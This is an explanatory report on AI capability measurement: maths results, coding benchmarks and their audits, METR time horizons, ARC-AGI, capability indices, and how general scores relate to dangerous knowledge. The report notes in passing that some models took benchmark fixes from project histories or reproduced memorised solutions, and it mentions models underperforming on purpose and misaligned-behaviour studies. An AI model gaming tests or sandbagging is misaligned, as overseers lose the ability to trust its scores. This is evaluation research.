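The three withdrawals are only 0.4% of the manuscripts, but they reflect only the errors found within a day. According to the Xena Project, about 45% of the papers came with Lean code, so people had to find any mistakes in the other roughly 400.

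OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If failed attempts took as long, the total including them was about 32 hours per result.

A solve rate also depends on which problems are chosen. Another model might solve 20% of an easier list and still be weaker. The October figures are good evidence that the model can produce a lot of new mathematics, but a fixed list such as Bloom's is better for comparing models.

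### Is solving problems the right thing to measure?

On September 11, 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems. They objected that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding, which is the real goal, and that companies harm mathematics when they treat famous problems as a benchmark.

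Mathematicians value a hard problem partly for the ideas people develop while working on it. If a model produces a proof that nobody can follow, the problem is solved but those ideas may be missing. Harris made a similar point in June in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (2026). Even Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told The Washington Post (2026) that he saw understanding as the models' current weakness. He said that mathematicians solve a problem as part of a broader programme, which the models don't have.

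The best argument for testing models on open problems is that it directly measures whether they can advance a field. Adamczewski and Bloom make this argument, but also accept that finding the right question is often harder than answering it, and that the effect on mathematics will depend on experts understanding the solutions. In response, OpenAI has taken advice from an independent group of mathematicians on how to release results, and has promised money for workshops on understanding the major results.

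The objection matters less for the government's purposes. An agency that wants to know whether a model could break a cipher needs to know whether it can find the method, even if nobody learns much from the proof. The objection is strong when judging a model's value to mathematicians. When Astra disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1931, Lean confirmed the proof, but Bloom still had to rework it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points, before he found it natural. First Proof's marks for explanation and citation begin to measure what mathematicians want.

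## How is ability in writing code measured?

Testers usually measure coding ability by running what a model writes. Each problem comes with a set of tests, small pieces of code that give the model's program an input and compare the result with the expected one. The model gets credit only if every test passes. This method accepts any program that works, whatever its style, and takes almost no effort to repeat. But tests try only a few cases, whereas Lean checks every step of a proof, so a function for sorting lists might handle five ordinary lists correctly and crash on an empty one.

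### One success in several attempts

HumanEval, which OpenAI published in 2021, has 164 short Python problems. Each gives the model the first line of a function and a description of what it should do. OpenAI's Codex model solved about 29% of them with one attempt per problem and about 70% with 100. Results like these are reported as pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts passes all of a problem's tests.

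Making exactly *k* attempts at a problem would give only a single yes or no. Testers therefore make a larger number of attempts, *n*, count the *c* that pass, and work out what would happen if they drew *k* of the *n* at random. There are C(*n*, *k*) ways to draw them, and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) of those contain nothing but failures. So

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

If a model makes 10 attempts at a problem and 3 pass, there are 252 ways to choose five of the attempts. Only 21 of these contain nothing but failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The same attempts give a pass@1 of 0.30. A benchmark's score is the average pass@k over its problems.

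Using the 30% success rate to estimate the chance of at least one success in five attempts, as 1 − 0.7⁵ or 0.83, gives a result that is too low on average. The 30% is itself only an estimate, and underestimating the rate lowers the result by more than overestimating it by the same amount raises it.

Pass@k is a fair measure for someone who can recognise a correct attempt, such as a programmer who already has good tests, or for an attacker who loses nothing by failing. It overstates the model's usefulness when the user can't tell which attempts are correct. The benchmark's hidden tests identify a working program, but a user with those ten programs and no tests has a 30% chance of choosing one that works. For an agent that acts without supervision, the relevant measure is the chance that all attempts succeed, rather than at least one, and this falls as the number of attempts rises.

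Extra attempts also make it more likely that a wrong program will pass weak tests. If 2% of attempts are wrong but pass anyway, 100 independent attempts have an 87% chance of including at least one. HumanEval had fewer than eight tests per problem on average. In 2023, a project called EvalPlus increased the number about 80-fold, and some models' scores fell by more than a quarter.

### From short functions to real software

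By 2024 the best models scored above 90% on HumanEval, and its problems had been public for three years, so models could have trained on them. LiveCodeBench, released that year, addresses this second weakness by continually collecting new puzzles from programming contests and recording their dates, so that testers can count only the puzzles that appeared after a model's training data ends. One DeepSeek model did much worse on puzzles from after August 2023 than on earlier ones, which suggests that it had trained on some of the earlier ones. But contest puzzles still call for short, self-contained programs, while most professional programmers spend their time changing large programs that other people wrote.

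SWE-bench, published in 2023, tests whether a model can fix bugs and add features in existing software. It has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each task is based on a resolved "issue", a user's report of a bug or request for a feature. The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch, or set of changes. Two groups of hidden tests then check the patch. The first group fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The second group already passes on the old code and is run again to check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. When SWE-bench was published, the best model solved about 2% of the tasks.

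Some SWE-bench tasks were unfair because the issue was vague or the tests rejected correct fixes. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, three to a task, and kept 500. This set, SWE-bench Verified, became the standard coding benchmark in announcements of new models.

### Why OpenAI dropped the standard test twice

In the six months to February 2026, the best score on Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to find out whether the models or the tasks were at fault. It covered the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

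- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details that a correct fix didn't need. One task's tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that appeared nowhere in the description.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description never asked for. One original patch had fixed three issues, and the model saw the text of only one.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

This comes to about 82 tasks. If nobody could solve those fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, so a model at 80.9% would be close to that limit. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI deliberately examined the tasks that were hard for its model.

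But GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the nearly impossible tasks. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning included information about it from the project's later release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test what three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had memorized, with up to 15 turns per task. Each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number. The unfair tests increased the advantage of memorization, because a model that had memorized the original fix could use the names the tests required.

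OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro instead. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, Pro has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, while Verified has only Python tasks. The best score on Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months. OpenAI audited Pro as well, and withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

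| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro (public tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks reviewed closely | 138 | 286 |
| Engineers per reviewed task | At least 6 | 5 |
| Tasks found faulty | About 82 | 249 by the engineers; 200 by AI agents with a researcher's final judgement |
| Share of the whole benchmark | At least 16% | 27–34% |
| Best score reported with the audit | 80.9% | 80.3% |

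The scores in the last two rows for Pro are hard to explain if the models solved the tasks properly. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solves every sound task gets 70%, so at least 10 points of the 80.3% must come from broken tasks. Some broken tasks are too easy because their tests don't check the whole feature, so an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. Copying may also explain some of the extra points. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro because some models took the fixes from the projects' stored histories.

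Both benchmarks consist of tasks collected automatically from work that programmers had done for another purpose. The programmers wrote their tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion that the model isn't shown. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write tasks specifically for testing models. This is slower and more expensive, but after the second audit it is hard to argue for collecting tasks automatically again.

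No single benchmark dominates. OpenAI lists Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which agents work through a terminal, among its tests for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI combines several software benchmarks into one scale, which reduces the effect of any one faulty test. On that scale, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 and GPT-6 Astra 164, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, but Astra led Epoch's overall index by 166 to 164. The developers of both models have since released newer versions.

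### Measuring tasks by how long people need

A manager can't tell from a score of 80% what work to give a model. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) proposed a more intuitive unit, the 50% time horizon. This is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks rather than how long the model works, and the model is typically several times faster than a person on tasks it completes.

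METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation calculates a model's time horizon. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can mark them. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours. The professionals are new to the code, so a freelancer could do a two-hour task in two hours, but someone who knew the project might need much less.

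Each model then tries every task six times, and reviewers look for cheating. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives the chance of success on a task of length *t* as

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 12 hours and *b* is 1, the model completes 80% of three-hour tasks, 50% of 12-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore three hours, a quarter of its 50% horizon. A company that needs dependable work should look at the shorter figure.

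The curve averages over very different tasks. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### How long is the horizon now?

In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and estimated that horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, or grown about 3.6-fold a year. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour estimate literally.

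The upper end of that interval is so high because the model failed too few tasks. To find the length at which a model succeeds half the time, testers need plenty of tasks that it usually fails. Otherwise the curve's position depends on a few results and on the formula. METR (2026) found that correcting one mistake in its statistics lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' horizons less. Since May it has warned that it can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with this set of tasks.

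Longer tasks are hard to create. Paying three professionals $100 an hour to attempt a 40-hour task would cost $12,000, and some of them would give up or get it wrong. The task also has to be a single piece of work, because a thousand separate one-hour problems are no harder than one of them. And a program has to be able to mark the result, which rules out much of what people spend a week on. In January, METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but it had timed people on only five of them and estimated the length of the rest.

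On November 20 METR published a new set with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. He puts the doubling time for task length at about 3.6 months, which would mean roughly tenfold growth in a year. Most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates too.

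In an outside analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's older calculation but treated the human task times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR also leaves out people who failed a task, and counting them raises the horizons by 28–47%. An error that changes every horizon by the same factor does not affect the doubling time. The doubling time would be wrong, however, if METR had used stronger professionals for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

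Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether the time a task takes people is a consistent measure of its difficulty for a model. Across 228 tasks and 26 models, tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as those that take 30. Going from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fast doublings in the lower range are weak evidence of how fast a model will improve beyond it.

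METR's new set also includes tasks that no program can score. In one, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal adds that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on this task, while a year ago every model was clearly below it. There are too few such tasks to estimate a trend, but they are a good reason not to assume that "a week of work" covers every kind of work.

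### Would anyone accept the code?

A project's maintainers may reject a patch even if it passes every test. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, to review 296 patches by five AI models dating from mid-2024 to late 2025. The patches covered 95 tasks, and the maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each one.

Maintainers disagree with each other and with their past decisions, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before. They accepted 68% of these. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a rate of 34% became 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 points lower in the maintainers' reviews than on the tests, with a standard error of 2.7 points.

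Some rejections were about style or the project's conventions, but in others the patch didn't fix the problem or broke something else. METR also found weak evidence that acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores, by about 10 points a year. This result disappeared when METR looked only at models that had been the best of their time.

These maintainers rarely found that the tests had been too strict. They reviewed failed patches for 27 issues and would have accepted a patch for only one of them. This does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's audit. OpenAI's engineers asked whether a task's tests *could* reject a correct fix, while METR asked whether the patches that models had written were good enough to accept, and a patch that fails an unfair test can still be bad. The sample is also small, so the true share of issues with an acceptable failed patch could be as high as about 19%.

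The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage in one respect, because each had a single attempt, while a human programmer would normally revise a patch after comments. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults. Newer models may also do better, but good test results still don't reliably carry over to practical use. In November, Hong gave six models real tasks from the work of Epoch AI's staff, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

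*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimated the difference using data from inside OpenAI and Google. By Naam's calculation, models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were around nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. The exact ratios deserve little weight, because Naam compared the companies' figures with extrapolations rather than with METR's own measurements of the same models, and because staff may assign vague or impossible tasks. The finding that horizons are shorter on real tasks is more believable, because OpenAI itself reported that its models do worse on its employees' tasks than on METR's original ones.

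### Do programmers work faster?

The most direct test of usefulness is to time programmers with and without AI. METR did this in the first half of 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for about five years on average. METR randomly chose whether AI was allowed on each task. Each developer worked both with and without AI, so differences in skill between developers mattered much less than if each had worked under only one condition.

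Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards still believed it had saved 20%. This is strong evidence against measuring productivity by asking people. It is weaker evidence about programmers in general, since these developers knew their projects extremely well and had high standards for what they would accept. The best models of the time already completed 40–52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. METR thinks its later results on maintainers make the slowdown slightly less surprising.

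A larger follow-up began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In the February 2026 results, developers returning from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on the time either group took.

The follow-up probably underestimated the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. If AI saved 40% of the time on half of all tasks and nothing on the rest, the true average saving would be 20%, but a trial in which developers withheld half of the tasks where AI helps would show only 13%. Measuring time had also become harder, since a developer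 might run several agents at once while doing something else. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but that the trial couldn't show by how much, and decided to change the design.

One alternative is to give everyone AI and vary which model they get. In a pilot from November 30, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active work to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. METR randomly assigned them to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody has to give up AI in such a trial, which removes the main reason for refusing to take part. But it measures only the gain from one model to the next, on one task whose result can be timed, and not how much faster either group worked than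 people without AI.

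## How is general reasoning measured, and do general scores predict dangerous ability?

Every reasoning test also measures some knowledge, because a model has to reason about something. The model may also have seen a similar question before and answer from memory. Testers can limit the problem by using facts that nearly everyone knows, or by inventing puzzles that need hardly any facts.

BIG-Bench Hard, published in 2022, mostly takes the first approach. Researchers picked 23 kinds of task from a larger collection because language models had not yet beaten the average human rater on them. Some need little knowledge, such as working out who holds which ball after a series of swaps. Others, such as recommending a film or judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible, partly test knowledge of films and sports. The early scores also understated the models' ability because the prompts did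 not ask for step-by-step reasoning. When researchers prompted OpenAI's Codex to reason that way, it beat the average rater on 17 of the 23 tasks. Later models did so well that Google researchers published a harder replacement in 2025.

### The ARC-AGI puzzles

François Chollet published the first ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019 as a test that requires almost no factual knowledge. The solver sees a few pairs of small grids of coloured squares. The solver has to work out the one rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as "fill every closed shape with yellow", and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles rely only on ideas that young children have, such as objects, counting and symmetry.

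ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, kept the grids but combined several rules in one puzzle or made a rule depend on its context. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, is a set of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to win. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the series, first tried the games on about 500 members of the public. It compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with the median for people who finished that level.

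When the interactive reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3 launched, every leading model scored below 1%, according to Buntz (2026) in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with OpenAI's own settings. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the difference to what the model carries forward from one move to the next. The standard scaffold keeps only the notes the model writes, while OpenAI's settings also keep its hidden reasoning. With OpenAI's settings, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

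The standard scaffold is better for comparing companies, and OpenAI's own settings are better for a safety assessment.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |

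These scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*. Ten releases from three companies since June have scored exactly 98.5% on the first version, so that is probably the highest possible score. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small are nearly equal on both sets of grid puzzles but 70 points apart on the games. Some of that gap may come from the scaffold, because GPT-6's listed score matches its run with OpenAI's own settings. Still, the gap is a reason not to treat "abstract reasoning" as one ability that any puzzle can measure.

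The series has not fully separated reasoning from experience either, because developers can generate endless practice puzzles in the same style and train a model on them before the test. ARC Prize said from the start that a perfect score on the games would not prove general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real problems.

### Easy questions, many times over

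Humanity's First Exam, the November 2026 test with the steaming coffee mugs, takes the opposite approach: its questions are easy for people, and a model has to get them right every time. Kelly and colleagues at Google started with questions that at least one of five leading models had failed at least once in four tries. Choosing questions this way also picks up faulty ones, as it did for Humanity's Last Exam, but Kelly's team took more care to remove them. Four people tried each question with only pen and paper, and the team kept it only if at least three got it right. The team then audited the remaining questions. Of 315 groups of related questions, 136 were left.

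Each group has four versions of one question, with small changes such as new names or a different layout, for a total of 544 questions in 20 categories. Each model answers every question six times. A group's consistency score is the chance that, if we draw four of the six answers to each version at random, all 16 are correct. If a model gets just one of its 24 answers wrong, 5 of the 15 possible draws for that version avoid the mistake, so the group scores only one third.

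This harsh rule spreads out models that look similar on a single try:

| Model | Right on a single try | Right every time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The exam doesn't show that models are less reliable than people. People answered only the original version of each question and got 90.8% right, which is below the best models' single-try scores. If a person had a 90.8% chance of getting each version right and the errors were independent, they would get all four right 68% of the time, even with one attempt at each.

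It is also only partly a test of reasoning. About 58% of the questions include a picture. Visual errors made up 73% of the wrong answers, and most of these were misjudged positions or miscounted objects. Cutting Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low reduced its consistency on mathematical and rule-following tasks from 97.5% to 55.1%, but on vision tasks only from 69.9% to 66.8%. In another 8% of the wrong answers, which bear more directly on reasoning, the model accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle and missed the changed detail. We would expect such errors if it was partly relying on memory.

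People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while models had trouble counting objects and reading text in images. The gap was even larger on a harder set of visual tasks, for which *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) reported 10.6% for the best of six models and 96.1% for people. Claude Fable 5, which had scored 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, scored 3.5% on these tasks.

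### How an index merges many tests

With so many tests, it is tempting to combine them into one number. A simple average doesn't work well because different models take different tests, and five points on a hard test may mean more than five on an easy one. Most indices instead use an item response model, which psychologists developed for school exams. It has the same form as the statistical model of ability and difficulty described earlier, with a slope, *a*, added:

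P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))),

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the item separates models near that difficulty. The Center's own index leaves out *a*, which amounts to assuming that all items separate models equally well.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) treats a whole benchmark as one item, so P becomes the expected score. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives WeirdML (a set of unusual machine-learning tasks) and the first ARC-AGI the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. For a model with an ability of 150, *θ* − *b* is 4.6, so its expected score is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.08 × 4.6)), or 59%, on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. At an ability of 170, the expected scores are 88% and 99%. The steeper benchmark is better for comparing models near its difficulty, but it saturates sooner.

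To estimate ability, we run the formula backwards. If a model scores 76% on WeirdML, its ability is

*θ* = 145.4 + ln(0.76/0.24) / 0.08 ≈ 160.

Different benchmarks give slightly different estimates of a model's ability. The index uses the model abilities, benchmark difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the scores, and reports a range around each model's ability. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the ECI covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models. To be included, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% are weak evidence of its ability.

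Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily, fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In its newsletter of November 11, 2026, it put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, a record, and GPT-6 Astra at 169. A week later it found GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with Fable 5.2. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a five-point lead equals about four months of progress. Five points would raise an expected score of 50% to 74% on a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, and to 60% on one with a slope of 0.08. Smaller differences deserve less attention because Epoch AI warns that values can shift when it adds other models and tests, and GPT-6 Astra's value was 166 soon after its release.

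A single score for general ability makes sense only if tests mostly agree about which models are better. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 (1 would mean identical rankings), with 0.79 for tests of the same kind and 0.68 for tests of different kinds. So one dimension describes most of the data. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that the largest remaining pattern is typical of Anthropic's Claude models, which tend to be strong as agents and weaker at vision and mathematics.

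### Do general scores track dangerous knowledge?

Memorandum 25 assumed that general ability bears on national security. *Safetywashing* (2024) was the first broad test of this assumption, though it had another purpose. Ren, Basart and colleagues tested whether "safety" benchmarks measure anything except general ability, because if they don't, a company could present an ordinary improvement as progress on safety. They combined 12 general tests, including BIG-Bench Hard, into one score for each of 26 chat models. They then compared the models' ranking on this score with their rankings on various safety tests, including WMDP's questions about dangerous knowledge.

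| WMDP subject | Correlation with general score | Correlation with training computation |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Chemistry | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Ren and colleagues report these correlations as negative because they count more dangerous knowledge as a lower safety score. The average correlation between pairs of general tests was only about 0.68. This comparison slightly overstates how closely WMDP tracks general ability, because WMDP was compared with a combined score, which contains less noise than a single test. Still, dangerous knowledge clearly rose with general ability.

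The models in that study ranged from one with half a billion parameters to some of the largest open models of the time. Across such a wide range, scores on almost any two tests correlate. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about models released years apart, which differ on nearly every task.

A general score predicts dangerous ability less well when the models being compared are closer in general ability. Suppose a general test and a test of dangerous ability each measure general ability plus something specific to the test, and the specific part varies between models with a standard deviation of 4 points. If general ability varies with a standard deviation of 10, the correlation between the tests is 10² / (10² + 4²) = 0.86. Among the latest models, where general ability might vary by only 3, the correlation is 3² / (3² + 4²) = 0.36, so the general score is a poor guide to which model is more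 dangerous.

CAISI's July 2026 results fit this. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored almost the same on the science test GPQA-Diamond, at 91.4% and 90.9%, but they scored 21.4% and 38.1% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in attacking part of a browser. PortBench, a general test closer to that task because it involves rewriting software tools, predicted the ExploitBench results better. The four models with scores on both tests ranked in the same order on each. Two rankings of four models would match by chance one time in 24, though such a match is easy to find after looking at several tests.

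General and dangerous abilities also don't always improve at the same pace. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the general index contains almost no cyber benchmarks, so Epoch built a separate cyber index with 34 more. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) used an earlier version with about 15 and estimated that Claude Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the trend in cyber ability (90% interval 3 to 13 months), while GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Even "cyber ability" can be too broad a category. Most of these tests measure how well a model exploits a known flaw, and the evidence for a jump in *finding* flaws was weaker, partly because companies had also started spending far more on the search. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

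### Knowledge, safeguards and behaviour

A more knowledgeable model doesn't always give an attacker more help. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological topics, measuring what each model knew, how well it resisted repeated attempts to get around its safeguards, and how usable its answers were when it complied. Over 41 months, knowledge rose within every model family, as we would expect if it follows general ability, but resistance improved in only some families.

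The correlations between the three measures ranged from 0.33 to 0.56. These estimates are very rough because they are based on only 12 models. Using a standard approximation, the 95% interval for the highest correlation is about zero to 0.86. The AI judge gave much higher marks than three human experts, so Jin and colleagues use its scores only to rank models.

A general score may give some warning of what a model could help with, but almost none of how it will behave. In *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of whether models use dangerous tools under pressure, safety correlated at only about 0.10 with the models' ratings on the Arena leaderboard. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.45 between capability and misaligned behaviour for an original set of 21 models. The correlation shrank to −0.16 when the set grew to 40, and its direction varied between developers.

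### Models that break the pattern

A developer can separate dangerous knowledge from general ability. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes "unlearning", a method that alters a trained model so that it does worse on chosen topics. The method lowered scores on WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge, while mostly preserving general ability. Two models with the same general score can therefore differ a lot on such a test. The lower scores don't prove that the knowledge is gone, since further training might bring it back.

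A model with a low general score and a dangerous speciality is more worrying. A model trained on DNA sequences may be able to design new ones but unable to answer a question in English. It would fail nearly every test in the ECI, or not qualify for a score. Epoch AI acknowledges that specialised models can get low scores despite being very capable in their own field. No general benchmark can solve this problem, because general benchmarks don't measure such specialised abilities.

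Training for one field doesn't always produce such a gap. Meta trained its Code World Model mainly for programming, and the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that it did no better on tests of chemical and biological risk than other open models of similar ability. In that case, the model's general ability was a good guide to its dangerous ability. Programming data contain little about growing viruses, so this is weak evidence about a model trained on laboratory protocols.

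High general scores may also not translate into practical help for users, as in the laboratory trial where models' knowledge gave novices little measurable help. A high score is then a false alarm, at least for that kind of user. False alarms are acceptable in a first check if someone follows it with a better test.

### Using a general score to decide what to test

That is how METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* uses general scores. It is a template for developers whose models are well behind the best, and who may not be able to afford a full set of dangerous-capability tests for every release. Under the template, a developer can treat a model as safe from catastrophic misuse if it meets three conditions:

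1. It scores below a chosen mark on *every* general benchmark in a list, such as MMLU for knowledge, MATH for mathematics and HumanEval for code.
2. It also scores below a mark on cheap tests closer to the danger, such as finding errors in laboratory protocols or flaws in software. These marks should be well below the scores of human experts.
3. The developer has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

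If a model fails any of these, the developer has to run the full tests. The developer repeats them at least every six months, and for any model with four times as much "effective compute" as the last one tested. Effective compute is the computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in training methods. For some dangers, the developer can also argue that a model lacks an ability because it is no more capable in general than a model that testers have already examined.

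Combining the first two conditions adds less protection than it seems to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the general tests miss 10% of dangerous models and the cheap hazard tests miss 20%. If the misses were independent, only 2% of dangerous models would pass both. But the correlations above suggest that a model that does unusually badly on one will often do badly on the other, so the figure could be as high as 10%. The third condition is more valuable than another general benchmark would be, because it covers a type of model that both sets of tests could miss.

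METR leaves the marks blank, but suggests basing them on the best models of early 2024. Almost any serious new model would now exceed those marks, so nearly every developer using the template would have to run full tests. A developer should raise the marks only if full tests have shown that models at the higher level are safe enough, not just because the best models have improved. A given ability is no less dangerous because other companies' models have surpassed it. Developers might even need to lower the marks if outsiders find better ways of using old models.

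### Counting computation instead

The EU and California decide which developers have duties mainly by the amount of computation used in training. Ren and colleagues' results give this some support, since computation tracked dangerous knowledge about as well as the general score did. Computation is also a practical measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, in time to plan tests and security, and a model can't lower it by underperforming on purpose.

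Training an ordinary language model takes roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens operations. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU's line of 10²⁵. If better methods later let another developer reach the same ability with a third of the computation, the new model would need only 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The models that fall below a fixed line therefore become more capable each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, uses benchmark scores to estimate how fast such methods improve, which could help regulators decide when to move the line.

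Training computation also leaves out the effort a model uses while answering. On the standard version of ARC-AGI-3, Astra's score rose from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum, with no further training. A general score includes this gain if testers use the highest setting. Outsiders also often can't check training computation, because companies publish few training figures for recent closed models. This gap came up in discussion when Epoch AI launched its index.

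Computation helps identify which models need a testing plan before training begins, and general scores later help identify models that are more capable than their computation suggested. Developers should run the full tests if either measure exceeds its threshold. A small model trained on pathogen data could stay below both thresholds, so a regulator also needs to ask what the training data contain, which the developer can answer before testing.
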